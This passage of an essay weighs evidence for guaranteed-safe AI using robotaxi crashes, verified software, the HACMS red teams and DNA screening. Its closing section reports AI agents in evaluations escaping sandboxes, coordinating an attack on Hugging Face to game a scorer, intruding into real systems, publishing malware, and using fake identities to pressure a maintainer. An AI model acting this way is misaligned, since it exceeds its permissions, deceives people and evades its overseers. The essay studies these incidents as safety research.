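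They also recognised that no car can promise never to be in a crash. A car hemmed in on a busy freeway can do nothing if another swerves into it. Their specification, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), therefore requires only that the car never *cause* a crash. It is a mathematical version of five common-sense rules, one of which is not to hit anyone from behind. To obey that rule, a car must keep at least this distance from the one in front:

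d = max{0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)}

Here v is the speed of the car behind, u is the speed of the car in front, and ρ is the time the car behind takes to react. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers in that time if it accelerates at its maximum rate a, which is the worst case. Its speed is then v + aρ, and the third term is the distance it needs to stop from that speed if it brakes at b, the gentlest braking the rule permits. The last term subtracts the distance the front car travels before it stops if it brakes at B, the hardest braking the rule allows for.

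Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, about 45 miles an hour. The reaction time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration 3 m/s², the gentle braking 4 m/s² and the hard braking 8 m/s². The minimum distance is then 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres. A car that starts responding as soon as the gap falls to this distance will not hit the one in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a computer-checked proof of this for motion along a lane, together with monitors that measure how closely simulated cars follow the model.

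The proof depends on how other people behave. It holds only if the driver in front does not brake harder than 8 m/s² or roll backwards, and other drivers keep their steering and acceleration within set limits. In an emergency, pedestrians must continue in a straight line after a brief reaction time, and a car with a green light may assume that pedestrians at the kerb will stay there. The car's own sensors and brakes must also work as the engineers expect, which may mean a lower value of b on a wet road.

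If a self-driving car keeps a gap that assumes the driver ahead will brake at no more than 8 m/s², and that driver brakes at 10, the gap may be 5 metres too short and the car could hit the one in front at about 14 miles an hour. Engineers could rule this out by treating every car ahead as already stationary, but the required gap would rise to 68 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because traffic could not flow normally, and they want regulators to set reasonable values for such assumptions. Their model of other drivers therefore deliberately leaves out some things that drivers can physically do, so that the car can be useful.

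RSS also specifies when a car is responsible for harm, which is narrower than specifying harm itself. If a pedestrian steps out when a car is already too close to stop, the car can follow the rule and still injure them. The rule can be checked partly because it assigns responsibility, which courts and regulators have had a century to work out for road traffic.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, an empty robotaxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a woman and then dragged her underneath it. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the accident, mainly from a report that Cruise commissioned.

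The woman entered a crosswalk after the lights had turned against her. The Cruise car accelerated while she crossed in front of it, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. In the next lane, a Nissan with a human driver hit her at 21.7 miles an hour and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The software had been tracking both the Nissan and the woman, but apparently had no way to represent a collision between them, and it lost track of her on impact. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, braked hard and stopped.

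The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second. Cruise had programmed it to pull out of the traffic lane after a side collision, and the software had wrongly classified the impact as one. The car reached 7.7 miles an hour and dragged the woman 20 feet before slipping wheels triggered another stop. She survived with severe injuries. Koopman's longer analysis, *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), notes that the manoeuvre was meant to improve safety by reaching a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a safe state after something has gone wrong.

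Everyone at Cruise knew that a car must not injure pedestrians, but the software did not account for one way this could happen, in which another vehicle throws a person into the robotaxi's lane and the robotaxi traps her. Cruise's staff initially called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". Koopman disagrees because he thinks it is quite foreseeable that a car will knock a pedestrian into another lane. He does not know whether Cruise had considered and accepted the risk or had never tracked it.

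RSS might have slowed the car while the woman was crossing its lane, but it is not clear that it would have handled what happened next, when another car hit her and threw her. RSS compares the car with each other road user separately, so it does not account for collisions between two of the others. A person thrown by a car also moves outside the limits it assumes for pedestrians.

Koopman's remedies do not require anyone to predict where the pedestrian would land. The car could have slowed down near an imminent collision, and after hitting a person it could have stayed put until a human checked the scene. Such rules cover collisions from many causes that nobody has listed. But Cruise may have had a reason to move its cars quickly, because officials had complained for months about robotaxis blocking streets and emergency crews.

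### Waymo's injury record

Waymo's record suggests that failures of this severity need not be common. Waymo reports on its safety page that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82 per cent. They were involved in about 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, 95 per cent fewer than the roughly 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. They were also involved in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93.

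The human figures come from police records for the counties where Waymo operates, weighted towards the districts where its cars drive most. Waymo also adjusts the human injury rate upwards, because an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to police. That correction is uncertain, but without it the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower.

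Waymo carried out this analysis itself, but its method has appeared in peer-reviewed papers and outsiders can download the data. The company also worked with the insurer Swiss Re to compare insurance claims. According to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo's cars had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers in the latest generation of vehicles, over 25.3 million miles. Newer brakes and warning systems therefore probably do not account for much of the difference.

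These figures support only limited conclusions. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and neither Waymo's data nor the human data includes much driving in snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars keep to urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Deaths are also too rare for a firm comparison, at a little over one per 100 million miles on American roads. *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (Zipper, 2026) still answers that nobody knows.

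Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96 per cent, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48 per cent. We would expect this difference if Waymo's cars rarely cause crashes but cannot stop other drivers from running into them.

### Recalls and stoppages

Over the same period, Waymo's cars repeatedly mishandled situations that a human driver would recognise. In September 2025, one drove round a stopped school bus that had its lights flashing, which the company's co-chief executive called an "edge case". Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars that December after several such incidents, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. That month, its cars also stopped in traffic during power cuts in San Francisco and caused gridlock.

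On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car entered a flooded lane on a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. Nobody was hurt. *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (IBTimes UK) explains that the software had detected the water and slowed the car but did not stop it. The same day, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could drive by tightening its weather limits and updating its maps, before its engineers had found a permanent remedy. It later recalled 3,791 cars.

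Freeways proved harder for Waymo's cars, which by June 2026 had driven into closed freeway construction zones at least 13 times, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*, and the company recalled 3,871 vehicles. One possible reason given in the recall filing, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", so a precaution against those hazards may have led the cars into the construction zones.

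Waymo updated the software and returned to freeways in July. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* gives these dates and reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the cars from freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo then suspended driverless freeway service elsewhere. Later that month it filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

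When the freeway service began, a Waymo engineering director had already noted that construction and police activity can be different on freeways. Engineers knew about the general hazard of roadworks, but they had not found all the situations in which their cars would fail to respond to it. A single entry in a list of hazards, such as "construction zone", can cover many such situations.

The freeway failures are compatible with Waymo's good injury figures. Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in the November construction-zone incidents, and its human baseline excludes freeways. But an injury rate doesn't measure a hazard until somebody is hurt, and a car that drives at speed among construction workers is dangerous even if it has not yet hit anyone. The regulator was right to act before the injury statistics changed. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*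 (2026) found that the company's crash rate per million miles was falling at the time.

### How many surprises are left

Waymo's approach of fixing each problem as it appears works well if a few kinds of surprise account for most of the risk. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that real-world surprises may instead have a "heavy tail", with a very large number of kinds, each very rare.

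In two hypothetical cities, a car meets one surprise every 1,000 miles. The first city has 10 kinds of surprise, each of which occurs once in 10,000 miles. After 100,000 miles, engineers have probably seen every kind several times and can fix them all. The second city has 100,000 kinds, each of which occurs once in 100 million miles. After 100,000 miles, the engineers have seen about 100 surprises, nearly all different. Fixing every one would prevent only about a thousandth of future surprises.

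Engineers can use the Good-Turing estimate to get some idea of which city they are in. If n is the number of recorded surprises and f₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once, the chance that the next surprise is of a new kind is about f₁/n. For example, if 200 of 1,000 recorded surprises were of kinds seen only once, that chance is about 20 per cent.

If we remove one of the 1,000 records at random, its kind will be missing from the other 999 only if the record was one of the 200, so the chance is 20 per cent. The next record to arrive has about the same chance of being a kind not yet seen. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) gives the exact version, in which the estimate is correct on average for a sample one record smaller.

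An estimate is not an upper limit. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), which tests such methods on records of AI use, gives a limit that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

f₁/n + (1 + √2)√(ln(4/δ)/n)

For the 1,000 surprises, the limit is about 36 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Even if every recorded kind had appeared at least twice, the engineers would need about 25 million records to lower the limit to 1 in 1,000.

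To turn the estimate into a rate, engineers also need to know how often surprises occur. If a car meets one every 10,000 miles and 20 per cent are of a new kind, it meets a new kind every 50,000 miles. Waymo's fleet drove roughly 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026, so at one new kind per 50,000 miles it would meet more than 300 each month.

The answer depends on how finely engineers sort the records. If they treat every arrangement of cones as its own kind, almost every record will be unique, but if they treat all roadworks as one kind, the November incidents were nothing new. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) partly addresses this by estimating how much of a system's use falls in situations with too few past examples, instead of counting only those with none. The estimate also ignores severity. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares a severe crash to a lottery's grand prize,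 which a sample of tickets is unlikely to contain even though it matters more than all the small prizes.

### When the source of surprises changes

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that past and future records are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. The assumption that the distribution does not change, which statisticians call stationarity, is doubtful for robotaxis. Koopman (2025) warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, that every software update and every change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. Updates that repair known faults also change the system that the records describe. Waymo could not learn from its years on surface streets how often its cars would meet something new on freeways.

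Records may not be independent even when their source does not change. *Next-token functional estimation* (2026) constructs a case in which every kind arrives in a run of at least two. Suppose that either two or three cars, with equal probability, mishandle each new traffic layout before anyone intervenes, and that layouts hardly ever recur. Almost no kind then appears exactly once, so after 1,000 records the estimated chance that the next record is of a new kind is at most 0.2 per cent. The true chance is about 40 per cent, because the average run is 2.5 records long. The problem is realistic, since seven Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area on a single day in May 2026.

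### How far the result carries

Waymo's results are good evidence against the claim that an open environment alone makes a narrow specification useless. Its engineers did not have to encode everything people value, and their list of hazards was plainly incomplete. The company still achieved a low injury rate with a fallback, regular updates and the power to withdraw from a type of road. These results are the best practical support for the bounded version of the argument from engineering precedent. They do not support the stronger promise of GS AI, because observing a low injury rate does not prove a limit on it. Waymo relies on a separate safety case, rather than its crash statistics, to establish that a new version is safe enough to release.

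The company's agent lacks most of what made this possible. A robotaxi does one task that millions of people also do on the same streets, so its safety can be compared with theirs. The main kinds of harm are few and usually visible at once, and police and insurers already count them. Nobody has a comparable record of how much harm the founder of a new kind of company normally does per year, and some of that harm might take years to appear.

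A robotaxi can also stop, and in most places a stationary car is much less dangerous than a moving one. The woman under the Cruise car and the gridlock in San Francisco show that choosing how and where to stop still takes care. But if an AI agent stops halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system, doctors may be unable to use either the old system or the new one. The agent's owner would need to know a lot about hospitals to say which state was safe.

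## Evidence from verified software and screening systems that face adversaries

Nobody was trying to lure Waymo's cars into floods or construction zones, but companies that write software or sell synthetic DNA also face people who want to cause harm and will study a safety rule to find a way around it. Stopping these people is a harder test of a narrow specification than achieving a low accident rate.

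### Accidents and attackers

Suppose a program fails on only one of the 2⁶⁴ possible values of an input. If a million random inputs arrive every second, it will fail about once every 585,000 years. An attacker who reads the code may find the value in an afternoon and can then send it as often as they like.

For accidents, engineers can calculate Σ pᵢcᵢ, the sum of each hazard's probability multiplied by its severity. Against a capable attacker, the relevant figure is closer to the largest cᵢ among the hazards the attacker can find and trigger, and a hazard's low probability of occurring by chance gives no protection. Redundancy also helps less, because a saboteur can disable two backup generators that would rarely fail on the same night by chance.

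*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) draws the same contrast between safety certification, which has traditionally assumed "random, independent failures", and security engineering, which has to assume an "intelligent and informed adversary" who can drive a system into its failure modes. Aviation's limit of 1 in a billion applies to the first kind of failure, since the FAA leaves sabotage out. The formula (1 − ε)ⁿ for a proof that relies on an imperfect model also treats errors in the model as chance events, but an attacker who knows of one error can exploit it at the first step.

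A proof is useful against attackers because it covers every input in its model, even improbable ones, so attackers have to look for something the model leaves out.

### A compiler with a proof

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor. CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C, comes with a machine-checked proof that the instructions it produces do what the original program does. That requirement is nearly the whole specification, but people still had to define how C and the processor behave. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) reports about 6,000 lines for the compiler, 4,000 for those definitions and 32,000 for the proof.

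In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and other compilers with a tool called Csmith, which generates random C programs, translates each one with several compilers and compares the results. If the results differ, at least one compiler is wrong. Over three years the team reported 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used compilers.

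CompCert had bugs as well. Six made it silently produce wrong code. All six were in the front end, the stage that first reads the program, and the proof did not yet cover that stage. Two more bugs arose because the model of the PowerPC processor omitted the limit on a 16-bit field. CompCert produced code that put the number −44,432 in that field, which is too small to hold it, and the next program in the chain rejected the code.

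CompCert's main developer extended the proof to some of the front end, partly in response to these reports. By early 2011, Csmith could find no wrong-code errors in the development version, although Yang and colleagues had spent about six years of processor time looking. They also found no bugs in CompCert's middle stage, which optimises the code, though they had found bugs in that stage in every other compiler. In GCC, 49 of the 79 bugs were there.

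Csmith generates programs at random, however, so its results are better evidence about accidental errors than about attacks. Regehr, one of its creators, later ran a million random programs through each of two newer versions of CompCert and found no errors. GCC made one error in the first run, but in the second, GCC and Clang, LLVM's C compiler, also had none. Years of testing and repair had apparently made the unverified compilers almost as reliable as CompCert on random programs. But a million programs without an error show only, at 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about 3 random programs in a million fail. If any such programs exist, an attacker can choose one deliberately instead of hitting it by chance.

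### Breaking into a helicopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested verified software against a "red team" of professional hackers. From 2012, its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two pilots. The red team first spent six weeks attacking the original vehicles and found serious weaknesses in all of them. They could connect to the quadcopter in flight, stop it from responding to its operator, crash the operator's computer and take over the controls.

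The researchers then wrote about 80,000 lines of new code for the quadcopter and proved three things about it:

- No message or calculation can make the software read or write memory that it should not touch, which rules out a large family of attacks.
- The quadcopter discards every message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials.
- Every valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually has its effect on the motors.

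These statements describe what the software does with every possible message instead of listing attacks, so they also cover attacks that nobody has invented yet. They do not cover everything that could go wrong with the radio link. As Fisher and colleagues note, an attacker can still jam the signal, and the third statement applies only to messages that arrive.

The red team got another six weeks, with all the source code and design documents, to disrupt the new quadcopter by radio. They failed.

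The next version was more realistic because it included ordinary, unverified software. One of the quadcopter's computers ran a camera program on Linux, next to the code that communicated with the ground. A microkernel called seL4 kept the two apart. A microkernel is the innermost part of an operating system and controls what every other program may use. Its developers had proved that seL4 meets its specification and can isolate programs from each other.

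This time the red team received full administrator rights inside the Linux section, as if they had already broken into it. After six weeks, they had not broken into the vehicles from outside or escaped from the Linux section. In one test they attacked from on board the quadcopter in flight. They destroyed the camera program, but the quadcopter kept flying normally. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in handling between the verified software and the old software.

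Quanta Magazine (2016) pointed out that the hackers had more access than real attackers could expect. DARPA later invited everyone at the hacker convention DEF CON to try, and its programme manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine that nobody succeeded. A failed attack is weak evidence by itself, since a better team might have succeeded. The red team had also reported weaknesses during the work, which the builders could fix before the next round. But the proofs give reason to expect other attackers to fail too, as long as their attacks stay within the proofs' assumptions.

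Darren Cofer, who worked on the programme, claimed more. In Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017), he said that his team had proofs that its systems "do not have vulnerabilities that can be exploited by an attacker". Fisher and colleagues are more careful, and warn that the results apply only if the assumptions hold and that a guarantee may be weaker than its users need.

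HACMS is the best precedent so far for the bounded version of the argument. Its specifications were narrow, none required a theory of human values, and they withstood people who were paid to defeat them. The seL4 test is also encouraging for containing an AI, because the designers only had to limit what any program in one section of the vehicle could do to the rest of it, without predicting which program the red team would run.

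This protects the rest of the vehicle but not the confined program's own job, as the loss of the camera shows. If the agent that runs a company worked inside such a section, it could not take over the computer, but it could still send a fraudulent invoice if its owner let it send invoices.

### Where the proofs stopped

HACMS assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that attackers could not touch it. Fisher and colleagues also mention side channels, which leak information through a system's physical behaviour, such as how long a calculation takes, but their paper deals only with programming errors. In January 2018, researchers disclosed the Spectre attacks, which showed why such exclusions matter. Many processors guess which instruction will come next and start work on it early, leaving traces that an attacker can use to read secrets from a program with no errors. A proof that treats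 the processor as simply following its instructions does not cover these attacks.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for similar gaps in software in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They spent more than eight months studying three systems with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs. Each system keeps copies of the same data on several computers, which have to stay in agreement even if messages get lost.

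| Part of the system | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashes when a request arrives in two pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool may accept an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | The rules allow a server to carry out one request twice |
| The proved protocols | 0 | |

In one system, Chapar, the proof assumed a reliable network, but the servers used a method of communication that can lose or repeat messages. Suppose Alice stores "no question yet" and then replaces it with a question. Bob reads the question and stores an answer. If the network then delivers Alice's first message again, the old text overwrites the question, and Carol finds Bob's answer but no question. The proof was supposed to rule out this error, but it did so only for the modeled network, which never repeated messages.

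Another system, Verdi, had a bug that an attacker could exploit. A user could hide a second command inside the name of the item they requested. The server then sent two replies where the user's program expected one, so each later request received the reply to the previous request. A random test is unlikely to produce such a name, but an attacker would try it early because hiding commands in data is an old method of attack.

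These were research prototypes, and 16 bugs in three systems are a small sample. Fonseca and colleagues also left the operating system and the hardware out of their search. Still, they found no bugs in the protocols, which is impressive because mature systems without proofs have many there. The faulty connecting code, specifications and tools were typically only a few hundred lines long, and the team built a testing kit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. Engineers who know which parts a proof doesn't cover can therefore focus their tests on those parts.

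The bugs found in CompCert were likewise in its unproved front end and its description of the processor. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly blame aviation accidents on errors in the requirements rather than failures to meet them. In all these cases the proofs held within their models, and the problems came from an assumption or from the boundary between proved and unproved parts.

Verified software could probably end the contest between hackers and defenders over some kinds of bug. Proponents of guaranteed safe AI hope it could end the contest entirely, but attackers can turn to weaknesses that a proof about code does not remove. Fisher and colleagues name several, including weak passwords, users who misuse their access and poor physical protection.

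### Faster proofs with AI

Until recently, proving software correct took too much work for most projects. The proof for seL4, a program of about 10,000 lines, took 11 person-years. According to Donaldson, the developers needed about one more person-year to repair the proof after adding a single feature.

Language models have changed this quickly. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) describes an AI system that proved 128 of 129 functions in a set of program modules. It also cites a test in which the best combination of model and tools solved over 80 per cent of 849 tasks from eight verified software projects. Donaldson, who has worked on both verification and testing at Imperial College London, thinks the leading models of late 2025 marked a step change. An ordinary program checks each finished proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it.

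However, a proof can pass the checker even if people proved the wrong property. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) argues that the usual methods can show that a program meets its specification but offer little help in judging whether the specification captures what people meant. The benchmark in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) uses 400 problems to test both whether an AI's specification covers the stated requirement and whether its code satisfies that specification. This should expose many bad specifications, but not a hazard that the requirement itself omits.

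So far, AI mainly speeds up proofs within a model. It may also let engineers extend proofs to more of the software, including the connecting code where Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs. That would be valuable, especially now that attackers can use AI too. But a faster proof adds no facts about how a processor leaks secrets or how people respond to advice. Donaldson also doubts that AI changes the basic limits of automatic verification, because a language model cannot reduce the number of states a system can be in.

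Donaldson's own project, Keystone, shows that a proof about AI software can fall far short of a guarantee against harm. The project, which ARIA funds as part of its turn to cybersecurity, aims to verify the software that runs language models for many customers at once. Donaldson likes this target because its specification is unusually clean: each piece of text the model produces is a fixed mathematical function of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the preceding text. If a chatbot recommends a fatal dose of a medicine, the software still meets this specification as long as it computed that answer correctly from the weights and the preceding text.

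Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software testing tool, makes a broader criticism in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks even a small language model has far too many weights for anyone to verify usefully. Proponents of guaranteed safe AI largely agree, and want to check an AI's proposed actions against a world model instead. Hatfield-Dodds thinks somebody would still have to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. Their list of answers would also be incomplete, but they would not have to present it as a guarantee.

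He also doubts that people could avoid the problem by using AI only to write verified software tools. Such tools would perform worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. And once a tool can recommend the best action, somebody can connect it to a robot and have it act repeatedly.

### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make synthetic DNA want to refuse orders that could help someone start an epidemic. Proponents of guaranteed safe AI have suggested specifications for this screening, which are among the few proposed formal rules against a biological harm. The screening system can only accept or reject an order, but the ways to cause harm are open-ended, and some customers may be looking for one.

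A safe rule has to refuse every dangerous sequence, but it also refuses some harmless ones. The simplest rule is to refuse any sequence that closely matches one on a list of known dangerous sequences. This turns away few legitimate customers, but it misses dangerous sequences not on the list. Researchers have found gaps in existing screening.

Proponents have therefore sketched a rule that does not depend on knowing the pathogens. The machine would refuse any sequence unless a model showed that the sequence could not help a virus enter human cells. This requires modeling what happens at the surface of a cell, but not simulating the whole body. The rule deliberately overapproximates the danger, because many things that can enter a cell do no harm.

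Some gene therapies have to enter cells to work, so the machine would refuse them too. If it refused sequences whose products attach to human cells, as a later step in the proposal does, it would also block many useful drugs. A company might receive 100,000 orders a month, one of them dangerous. If matching against a list wrongly stops 0.1 per cent of the harmless orders, it stops about 100 a month. If the broader rule wrongly stops 2 per cent, it stops about 2,000, many of which may come from medical researchers.

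Proponents respond that scientists could develop antibodies in advance against each potential threat, so that companies would refuse only the sequences for which no antibody could be found. Hospitals would need to be able to make the antibodies, and a monitoring network would watch for outbreaks. Proponents concede that this is beyond present abilities. The plan would also change the guarantee, because people would rely on a treatment arriving in time instead of on the machine preventing dangerous DNA from being made.

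Hatfield-Dodds criticised an earlier proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro, which he understood as requiring machines to verify that DNA is safe for humans. He said this asked for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since scientists do not know what much of human DNA does. That objection is fair to a general test of safety, but less fair to Tegmark and Omohundro's narrower example of a machine that cannot make certain pathogens. The cell-entry rule falls between the two. It doesn't require a complete theory of the human body, but it requires reliable predictions of how proteins that nobody has ever made would behave.

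Those predictions would have to be reliable against an adversary. A model that misjudges one random sequence in a million would protect very well against honest mistakes, but an attacker would look for the sequences it misjudges. HACMS's researchers could prove statements about every possible message because people had designed the computer and could write down how it responds to each instruction. Biologists have to infer how human cells respond from experiments, because nobody designed the cells.

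The rule also omits some harms. A toxin can kill people without any virus entering their cells, and a disease of wheat or cattle could cause a famine without infecting anyone. "Dangerous DNA" therefore covers more than "DNA that helps a virus infect people", even though the kinds of harm looked settled in this case.

Critics also point out that even if a published proof is valid, a buyer or inspector cannot easily tell whether a particular machine matches the design in the proof or whether someone has altered it. Proponents suggest cryptographic checks and special hardware, which would help, but inspectors would then have to trust that hardware.

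I think the cell-entry rule is a better kind of specification than a list, because it could stop a pathogen nobody has seen before. But without a model of cells that biologists have good reason to trust, the rule would be more useful as a second filter that sends doubtful orders to human experts than as the basis of a guarantee.

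## Evidence from general AI systems in testing and use

Unlike a DNA screening machine, a general AI agent with a computer can write programs, open accounts and message strangers. In the summer of 2026, the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), each found that agents under test had used these abilities against real people or organisations. In these cases, the safeguards had to withstand the AI itself rather than an outside attacker.

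The open-endedness objection predicts surprises like these. But people can be surprised by the kind of harm, by how it came about or by what the agent did, and only a surprise about the kind of harm would mean that they had left it off their list.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and was not supposed to reach the internet or other agents. It could fetch standard software packages from an internal company service. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards in its public products.

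On 8 July, agents stuck on their tasks began leaving each other messages through the package service, and some later reached the internet. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the episode for METR and Redwood Research, another independent AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and downloaded private code.

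Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of them. These were 22 per cent of the set but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. In their written reasoning, many agents concluded that the scoring program would check how they had obtained each answer, and they searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool the program. It made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

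Two assumptions about isolation failed: that the package service would only deliver packages, and that agents in separate sandboxes would work separately. According to OpenAI's technical report, its controls were meant to prevent uncontrolled network traffic, among other risks, so OpenAI had listed both the hazard and the harm, but not the route.

The agents' collective behaviour was also new. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. An analysis of one agent at a time cannot represent this, just as Mobileye's driving rule cannot represent a collision between two other road users. Such an analysis also gets the probabilities wrong. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. If they cannot communicate, about one gets out on average. If the first one out can tell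 the rest how, there is a 70 per cent chance that all 1,200 get out.

OpenAI had several warnings of the hazard, but the people deciding whether to resume the tests did not take them into account. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym test but advised that nobody needed to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down the package service. The security team then removed exposed credentials, blocked the weakness it knew about and rebuilt the service. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day. The leaders who dealt with the outage did not know about the first board, or did not see why it mattered.

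### Two more failed assumptions

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its model Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations.

Anthropic had told Claude that the test was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding with the firm that supplied the test environment. In one scenario, the invented target had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, Claude entered the real company's systems, where it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another scenario, Claude published malicious software on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour.

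The internet connection was open, so Claude didn't have to break out of anything. Even a valid proof that Claude could harm nobody in a world without an internet connection would not have applied to these runs.

Claude was also mistaken about its surroundings. Before publishing the software, it noted in its reasoning that doing so on the real internet would be wrong. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. Under any specification that relies on an AI to interpret a rule in ordinary language, the AI may interpret the rule correctly and still break it because it is mistaken about the facts.

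The three models involved behaved differently when they encountered signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that the targets were real and continued. Mythos 5 reasoned about the signs and again concluded that it was in a simulation. The newest, a research model, stopped. Anthropic finds this somewhat encouraging but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

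Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. If such runs occurred independently at that rate, a developer who carried out 1,000 tests would have only a 4 per cent chance of seeing at least one. But we can infer little from this rate about any other test, because the incidents depended on a particular mistake in the set-up, and four of the six came from the same scenario.

By contrast, when AISI tested seven models on a cybersecurity challenge, it deliberately gave them internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It looked up the project's volunteer maintainers and used several invented identities to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of resulting real-world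 harm.

No agent broke out of AISI's sandbox. The testers had expected agents to use the internet only for the tools they needed. They had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because that instruction had seemed unnecessary for models trained to behave well. Deceiving people to get past a security check is an old kind of harm, but the attempt was a surprise because AISI had never before seen an AI agent try it on real people.

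Unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 with the other five models. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The testers had also made a mistake in some of the prompts, which gave agents reason to think they could not solve the challenge within its rules. The mistake cannot fully explain the unsanctioned actions, since AISI saw similar behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed.

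### What a guarantee would have required

The testers recognised these incidents as harmful without a theory of human values. The specification "No agent enters a computer outside the test without its owner's permission" would have prohibited the attack on Hugging Face and all three of Anthropic's cases. Verification would have been harder than specification, because it required a world model that included the weaknesses in OpenAI's package service and the open connection in Anthropic's test. The people who built or commissioned these environments did not know about either.

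This should worry proponents of guaranteed safe AI more than robotaxi failures do. Waymo has to send its cars into streets it does not control, but OpenAI and Anthropic were running tests in environments that were meant to be closed. The AI either opened those environments or found that they had been open from the start, whereas critics usually argue that a general AI will meet a world that is already open.

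Proponents can correctly reply that these incidents do not test GS AI, because none of the systems had a formal specification, a world model or a gatekeeper. The developers had not switched on their ordinary safeguards either. OpenAI later found that running the models with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure in these tests by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did.

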